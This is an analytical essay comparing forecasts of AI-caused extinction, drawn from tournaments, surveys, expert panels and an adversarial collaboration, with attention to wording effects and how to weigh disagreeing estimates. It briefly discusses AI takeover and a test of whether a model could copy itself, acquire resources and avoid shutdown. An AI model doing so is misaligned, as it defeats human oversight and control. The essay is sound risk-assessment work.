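An estimate made by multiplying probabilities still rests on one person's judgment at every step. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected the judgments of many people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions (those whose answers are known within about two years).

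Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at every stage.

Forecasters are hard to reward for accuracy about 2100, and impossible to reward for correctly predicting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the organizers instead paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. The organizers also asked dozens of questions about nearer dates, to learn later whether people who did well on those also did well on more distant ones.

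The median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a global catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. Measured in percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI.

| Median probability of extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
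|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates grows with time in percentage points but shrinks as a ratio. The experts thought extinction by 2030 was 200 times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction by 2100 eight times as likely. The ratio matters to someone who would accept a risk of at most one in a million, because the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is exactly at that limit and the experts' estimate is far above it.

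Superforecasters also distinguished sharply between killing many people and killing everyone. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely (4%) as AI (2.13%) to cause a global catastrophe by 2100. But they gave nuclear weapons only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a fifth of their figure for AI. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate that one in six AI catastrophes would cause extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes.

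The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was only 0.38%, partly because they doubted that very advanced AI would arrive in time. When the institute asked them to assume that it would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate, to above 1.5%. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For anyone who has since become more confident that such systems are coming, the conditional figure deserves more weight than the 0.38%.

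The organizers had hoped that the groups would learn from each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. The format may have been partly to blame. Participants wrote to each other in comment threads, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts' medians come from the unusually persistent ones who stayed.

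### How far members of the same group differ

The 88 superforecasters who estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 gave a median of 0.38%, but their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest one above zero. The 29 AI experts' estimates were less scattered, with nearly all between one in a thousand and near certainty and two far lower. But the same experts' estimates of the risk by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 experts on existential risk in general agreed most closely on the risk by 2100, though even their estimates differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

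A few participants answered exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports seven zeros for AI, six of them from superforecasters. Taken literally, a credence of zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind. Most of these people were probably rounding down a number they considered too small to matter, but anyone deciding whether to build the technology would want to know whether that number was one in a million or one in a trillion. Excluding the zeros, the middle 90% of answers from all experts and superforecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

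The tournament's statistics can make the estimates look more precise than they are. The organizers calculated a range of uncertainty around each group's median, and for the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes, the top of the range was only twice the bottom. That range reflects only the uncertainty in estimating a typical superforecaster's view from 88 people, and that view may itself be far from the true probability of extinction.

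Participants who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, although the arguments about AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war have little in common. At least part of the spread in the AI estimates must therefore come from something more general than people's views about AI.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Surveys involve more people than tournaments do and require less of each person. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) described the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and offered them $50 to take part. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They kept the invitation vague about the subject so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would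 not be more likely than others to respond.

The researchers did not all see the same question about extinction. Grace and colleagues randomly gave each person one of three versions, all of which counted a permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity along with extinction:

- What is the probability that future AI advances will cause this? The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.
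- What is the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause it? The median of 661 answers was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.
- What is the probability that future AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years? The median of 655 answers was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the version of the question, 41% to 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more. A year earlier, a smaller survey found the same medians for the two versions it included.

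These answers do not fit together well. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more probable than all of the ways together, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. People's preference for round numbers also exaggerates the difference, because a small shift of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. But the means differ too, by about three percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce with samples of this size. Naming a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, and people tend to judge what they can easily imagine as more likely.

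### How much the wording matters

The wording affected the public's answers far more. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute first gave examples of very unlikely events and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was about 1 in 30 million.

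With eight billion people alive, a 5% risk of extinction corresponds to 400 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 30 million to about 270. Arthur Compton supposedly set a limit of three in a million for the first nuclear test. Someone applying that limit would forbid a project if they accepted the 5% estimate and allow it if they accepted the estimate of 1 in 30 million.

One explanation is that people choose a position on a scale rather than a number. Percentages bring to mind the range from 1 to 99, where 1% or 5% seems like a natural way to express "very unlikely". In the "1 in so many" format, "1 in 20" looks alarmingly high next to the chance of a rare accident, so a person with the same vague opinion gives odds of one in millions. However, the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it does not separate their effects. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed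 doing so by giving one group percentages with examples of very rare events, such as death by lightning, and another group the "1 in so many" format with examples of common events, such as a coin toss.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, thought that wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less than the public, because most experts already had a view on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. The public's answer fell by a factor of more than a million. If superforecasters' answers fell by a factor of only a thousand, their 1% for extinction from all causes would become 1 in 100,000. Forecasters have rarely studied how to estimate very low probabilities, and the institute began a project on this after the tournament.

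AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Forecasts of the same event also varied with the format of the question. Researchers who named the year when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. A factor of two is much less than a factor of a million, but these questions concerned the researchers' own field and were not as strange as questions about extinction.

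Readers can also misunderstand a forecaster's sincere answer. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of one result in *Introducing LEAP*, about the expert panel it now runs, after readers objected. The question had asked forecasters to predict what other people would judge, not to estimate the probability that something will happen.

### What people estimated in 2026

That panel provides some of the most recent forecasts. Its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy answer new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of questions, from May and June 2026, which concerned a global catastrophe from AI, defined, as in the tournament, as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

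The institute asked for this probability under two assumptions about the state of AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2050 the figures were 1% and 5%, and for 2030 they were 0.08% and 1%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

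To get an overall figure from these, a person has to add their own view of how likely rapid progress is. If *q* is that probability, and if slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, someone who accepts both medians should put the risk by 2100 at

0.10 × *q* + 0.02 × (1 − *q*).

A person who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance gets a risk of 4%, and one who thinks it has a 75% chance gets 8%. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still give estimates that differ by a factor of two, only because they expect different progress over the next four years.

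Panel members also estimated the risk from all causes. For a scenario of rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% probability of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the danger to AI. For slow progress, the median share attributed to AI was about 30%.

Estimates depend heavily on the size of the disaster. The same experts put the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. News reports often use the word "catastrophe" for events closer to this size than to extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts, assembled by two research groups at MIT, who counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or very severe damage to democracy or privacy. They thought that most of the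 24 kinds of risk they considered had a more than 10% chance of causing one. Their answers are not evidence about extinction, because a million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity and the financial threshold could be met without any deaths.

People who work on existential risk give much higher figures than the panel. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in that field and in AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who expect no disaster seldom choose this work, which surely raises the figures. Respondents' comments also show that much of the estimated risk may be of disempowerment rather than extinction. One respondent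 put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, though not necessarily bad. Others would not count a future without human control as disempowerment if it still reflected human values.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports even higher estimates from people who came to hear Soares argue at Harvard that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Respondents were given the general question from the 2023 survey of researchers, but were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and chose from seven ranges instead of filling in a blank. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Even the lower range is about ten times the researchers' median. The survey does not show how much each of three factors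 contributed to this gap: the audience had chosen to attend, the added assumption ruled out government intervention, and only one of the seven ranges lay below 5%, where almost half of the researchers' answers would have fallen. The event had the strongest effect on people who knew little about the subject, 60% of whom moved to a higher range and none to a lower one.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question the researchers had answered, word for word, five times each. The median answer was 10%. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' had. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%.

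These 241 answers are not independent evidence for a figure of 10%. Language models learn from text that people have written, including reports of earlier surveys, and developers then train them further on how to answer sensitive questions. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo such material. It is harder to explain in this way why more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. But price is a crude measure of capability, and a better model might have learned the published estimates better.

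### Which estimates can be compared

The table gives the median estimate for each group and Carlsmith's individual estimate. "Disempowerment" means a permanent loss of human control, though the exact wording varies, as described above.

| Who, and when they answered | Event | Date and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
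| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | 1% |
| College graduates, answering in percentages | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | 5% |
| College graduates, answering "1 in so many" after examples | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
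| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | No date | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI | No date | 10% |
| Existential-risk professionals, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
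| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | No date, if AI companies are unimpeded | 40–60% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Language models, November 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | No date | 10% |

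Experts and superforecasters in the tournament can be compared directly, because they answered the same questions at the same time and in the same format. The two panel figures, 2% and 10%, come from the same experts, so the difference reflects only the assumption about progress. The language models and the 1,321 researchers answered the same question three years apart, so the wording is comparable, although the models' answers partly derive from the researchers'.

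The closest match to the existential-risk professionals' 25% is the researchers' 5% for the next 100 years, but the professionals were asked about every cause, whereas the researchers' figure covers only AI. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction from all causes was twice the AI experts' median for AI alone. Doubling the researchers' figure gives 10%, still far below 25%. Most of the remaining gap must come from differences in who answered or from developments in AI between 2023 and 2026.

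The panel's figures set only an upper limit on extinction. Anything that kills everyone also kills more than 10% of humanity, so a panel member's probability of extinction cannot consistently exceed their probability of a catastrophe. This limit applies to one person's estimates, not to the medians of different groups, so the tournament's AI experts did not contradict the panel by putting extinction at 3%, even though the panel gave only 2% to a much broader event under slow progress. The panel's figures are more comparable to the tournament superforecasters' 2.13% for a global catastrophe from AI, which used the same threshold and year but did not assume a particular rate of progress.

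An estimate of 10% appears three times in the table, and Hubinger of Anthropic also put the risk above 10%. These figures don't show growing agreement, because they cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger meant the death of every human within ten years, the researchers meant death or disempowerment through loss of control at any time, and the panel meant the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. The language models were probably trained on some of the earlier answers, so their estimates may not be independent.

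## Why the estimates stay apart, and whose should count for more

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%, and months of discussion hardly changed either figure. Some readers blamed the format. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander (2023) suspected that many participants had never seen the arguments about AI extinction and, with dozens of other questions to answer, had too little time to absorb them. By then the Forecasting Research Institute had already run a second study, which gave a small group much more time and one main dispute to work on.

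### Eight weeks of argument

The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together, describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The institute recruited 22 people to take part in April and May 2023. Eleven were "skeptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers, whom the organizers expected to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended some of these researchers.

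Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this more narrowly than most writers do, as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A permanent loss of human control would not count if many people still lived in reasonable prosperity.

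Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The skeptics also read a series of essays arguing for concern, and most questioned AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

| Question | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
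|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

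The debate explains little of the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, a development outside the study. A fourth moved some probability from catastrophe to AI takeover, which the definition of catastrophe left out. About as many skeptics lowered their forecasts as raised them.

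Ignorance of the other side's case does not explain the gap well either. When the organizers asked for the best three arguments on each side, each group's summary of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents wrote themselves. But people can repeat an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group still misunderstood them. The organizers had also picked people for their estimates, and the skeptics had already been through one tournament without becoming worried, so the study was likely to find people who resisted changing their minds. Adversarial collaborations like this one often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% called the matter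 complicated.

### What would change their minds

The organizers and participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* thought of about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute. They concentrated on questions that events would settle by 2030. The institute rated each question by its *value of information*, which measures how far a person expects the answer to move their own forecast. In the study's public data, one forecaster put the risk of catastrophe at 3% and saw a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. The cyberattack question had no value for that forecaster, who would have stayed at 3% either way. A question also scores low if one answer would change the forecast a lot but is very unlikely to be true.

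A person's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible answer, weighted by how probable they think each answer is. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. The forecast would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

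At least half the participants in each group had a question worth, on the institute's scale, about 5 to 10% as much as an infallible answer to whether the catastrophe will happen. A skeptic can expect to learn only so much, because a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore cannot expect more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, since a 10% chance of holding an estimate of 1% already contributes 0.1% to that average.

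The institute also calculated how much the answer to each question would narrow the gap between a skeptic's estimate and a concerned participant's. The most useful question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair, the answer would shrink the gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

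Arithmetic helps to explain why the figure is so small. Suppose one person puts the risk at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both see a 50% chance that the testers will find these capabilities. Each person's forecasts after a yes and after a no must average to their present forecast, so the gap between the two people must average at least the present 24.9 points. They can expect the answer to bring them closer only if they disagree about what the testers will find. A question could close much of the gap only if the two sides expect different answers by 2030 and the answer matters a great deal to their forecasts for 2100. But in the tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the near future while disagreeing about extinction.

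Rosenberg and colleagues add that people can read the same result differently. For example, a concerned participant may picture an AI that resists shutdown as defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a harmless laboratory result that only technically meets the definition. Better questions may also exist, since this was the first project to score AI questions this way.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, found a similar pattern when they had eight superforecasters rate questions drawn from interviews. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. It scored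 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.14% for a popular question about when machines would match human intelligence. The superforecasters are therefore hard to persuade in time, because the evidence that would most change their minds would come after many people had died.

### Two pictures of the default

As the table shows, both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work this century, but they disagreed about what would follow. Skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical capabilities, that society would respond to danger, and that killing everyone is very hard. When the question changed from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of humanity, the skeptics' median estimate rose about eightfold, to 1%, while the concerned group's rose only from 20% to 32%. The possibility of survivors therefore explains part of the gap, but the concerned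 group's median was still 32 times the skeptics' median.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. The groups gave similar probabilities that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within a thousand years. The concerned participants expected most of this danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it across the whole period. The groups' median dates for when AI will displace humans as the main force in the world are 405 years apart.

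The two sides' forecasts rest on different ideas of what happens if nothing special intervenes. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one, humans, arrived. Skeptics therefore said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas one concerned participant wrote that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If five independent conditions each have an 80% chance of holding, all five hold only 33% of the time, so either outcome can look unlikely to a forecaster who lists the conditions it requires and multiplies their probabilities.

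The skeptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Long arguments often fail, as the collider cases showed, but doubt about an argument cannot by itself justify a figure as low as 0.12%. Suppose the concerned participants' argument, if sound, implies a 50% risk. Even if the risk is zero whenever the argument fails, someone whose estimate is 0.12% can give the argument no more than a 0.24% chance of being sound, and so must be very confident that thoughtful people are wrong. A skeptic can reply that history is full of alarming arguments and that nobody can give each of them even a 1% chance. The reply has some force, although few of those arguments persuaded so many of the people building the technology.

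Several skeptics did not find their own figures reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. The skeptics' final median of 0.12% is 400 times the three-in-a-million risk that Arthur Compton supposedly accepted for the first nuclear test, so the risk exceeds a limit as strict as his whichever group is right.

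### Track records

People usually decide which forecaster to trust by looking at past forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce.

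Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
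| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. All four outcomes reflect the same surprise about language models, so together they favor the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. If the questions were independent, the ratios could be multiplied, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. This evidence applies only to forecasts of how fast AI improves.

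The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect fast technological change would explain both the experts' better forecasts on AI and their worse ones on climate. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. This somewhat supports the skeptics' habit of expecting slow change, though many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well.

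The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-run risks were close to zero. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on long-run forecasts comes slowly and that good short-term proxies are hard to find.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even a long track record could not reveal a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Telling them apart reliably would take about a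 hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

The result depends on that mix of questions. Suppose both forecasters answer a thousand independent questions about events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. The second forecaster gives each event 1%, which implies that about ten will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 0.004%. Researchers could therefore detect the exaggeration with enough questions about rare events, but they would still have to assume that skill in judging, say, rare industrial accidents carries over to extinction from AI.

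Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, if either does, because earlier research had found that experts forecast less accurately. The 2025 results do not support this preference. Superforecasters' expectations of AI have since moved closer to the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI can outperform highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

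Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI will improve. They predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model with that success rate on tasks of just over three hours.

### Selection and interest

AI experts know the technology better than most superforecasters do, but the risk of extinction also depends on politics, war and biology, in which few AI experts have any training. Some people labeled AI experts may also know less about AI than the label implies. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most of his colleagues. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small share of the participants.

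People who enter a field may also differ from outsiders before they learn anything in it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who expects such a powerful technology can reasonably think it dangerous. They say that in AI safety, giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. They suspect a similar bias among forecasters, whose community overlaps with groups that worry about existential risk.

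Selection can also lower the estimates. A person who believes that AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to help build it, as Jacob Coxon eventually did, and the people who stay in the companies will then be less worried on average than those who considered working there. On balance, selection could therefore raise or lower the estimates in a survey of AI researchers.

Low response rates add to the uncertainty. Grace and colleagues received answers from 15% of the researchers they wrote to in 2023, and in one version of their question 41% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If none of the 85% who did not reply agreed, the share among all the researchers invited would be about 6%, and if all of them agreed it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, particularly because the invitation was vague, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow this range.

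Financial interest is just as hard to correct for. AI companies' shareholders have reasons both to understate the danger and to exaggerate it, and researchers and organizations that depend on AI safety grants would lose income if funders stopped worrying. A reader who knows that a person has a financial interest still can't tell whether to raise or lower that person's estimate, or by how much.

As with the collider panels, if someone would have given the same estimate whatever they privately believed, it adds nothing to the arguments that come with it. A statement deserves more weight when it loses the speaker money or reputation than when it brings rewards. Participants in the adversarial collaboration appeared only under aliases, which reduced any reward for impressing colleagues. Their estimates stayed as far apart as ever, so a wish to look good in public is unlikely to be the main cause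 of the disagreement.

### When equals disagree

If neither track record nor motive favors one group, the disagreement itself may be a reason for both to reconsider. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes a theorem proved by the mathematician Robert Aumann: rational people with identical priors must have identical posteriors if their posteriors and their rationality are common knowledge. A person's *prior* is the probability they give a claim before considering some evidence, and their *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge if each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

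Suppose two people both start with an estimate of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. One sees evidence that multiplies the odds by ten and arrives at about 9%. The other sees unrelated evidence that divides the odds by five and arrives at about 0.2%. When they hear each other's figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Both then multiply the original odds by ten and divide by five, which gives 2 to 99, or about 2%. They now agree without having described their evidence, and their answer is well below 4.7%, the midpoint of their earlier estimates.

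The theorem does not apply if the priors differ, and the groups in the adversarial collaboration seem to have started from very different views of the world. The concerned group's initial median was equivalent to odds of 1 to 3 and the skeptical group's to odds of 1 to 999, a factor of 333 apart. If the two groups agree on the strength of some new evidence, it multiplies both sets of odds by the same number and leaves that factor unchanged. Only overwhelming evidence would bring the percentages close together. Evidence that multiplied the odds by 10,000 would raise the concerned median to 99.97% and the skeptical median to 91%.

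Philosophers have asked what people should do when they disagree with a *peer*, someone with equally good evidence and equally good judgment. Adam Elga and David Christensen hold that each person should give the other's view about as much weight as their own. In Christensen's example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has reason to think the other is more likely to have made a mistake, so each should become much less sure of their own figure, even if it is correct.

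Thomas Kelly objects that this makes the original evidence almost irrelevant. He argues that if one person has judged the evidence well and the other badly, the first has better grounds for their view, and disagreement alone does not cancel those grounds. He treats a peer's dissent as further evidence to weigh with the rest, and it may justify only a small change of view. But people who have judged the evidence badly usually feel just as sure that they judged it well, so Kelly's principle can be correct and still give people little help in deciding whether to keep their view.

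Applying either view to AI requires deciding who is a peer. Elga noted that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about so many related matters that neither regards the other as equally reliable. The same is true of people who disagree about AI risk. A skeptic may judge reliability by success with short-run questions and by caution about long arguments, while a concerned researcher may judge it by how well a person follows those arguments. Each standard favors the group that proposes it. The two groups tied in the 2025 results, which are the closest thing to a neutral test. Because the questions were short-run, the tie is only weak evidence that the groups are equally reliable about 2100, but an outsider with no strong view has no better evidence for taking one group's figure and ignoring the other's.

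The number of people on each side should count for less when their judgments are not independent. Participants in the collaboration said they would learn a great deal if their own peers changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mostly because they would infer that their peers had learned something important. When people rely on each other in this way, eleven of them may provide little more evidence than two or three.

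Alexander found the philosophy hard to apply to his own estimate. He had put extinction from AI at 33%, far above both groups in the tournament, and he could find no flaw in the tournament's incentives big enough to dismiss its result. He wants people who reject vaccines to defer to experts, and felt it would be hypocritical to exempt himself. But the skeptics' reasons seemed poor to him when he read them, and he lowered his estimate only to 20–25%. He also considered acting on the experts' figure while still reporting his own, so that anyone combining his estimate with the experts' would not count their opinion twice. People who publish estimates seldom say whether they have already taken other people's opinions into account, and how to combine the estimates fairly depends partly on whether they have.

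### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They say a probability can be justified to someone who doubts it by similar past cases, by a theory of the kind astronomers partly have for asteroid impacts, or by personal judgment. For extinction from AI, only personal judgment is available, and the judgments differ widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller.

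Their argument is also about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by forbidding companies to release their models openly, owes those people reasons they could not reasonably reject, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. They want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and to reject limits on AI development. They accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them.

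Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities are useful to policy even for rare and unprecedented events. Hickman worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and had helped write up the adversarial collaboration. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organizers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants in official hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. That assumption is harder to challenge when no one states a number.

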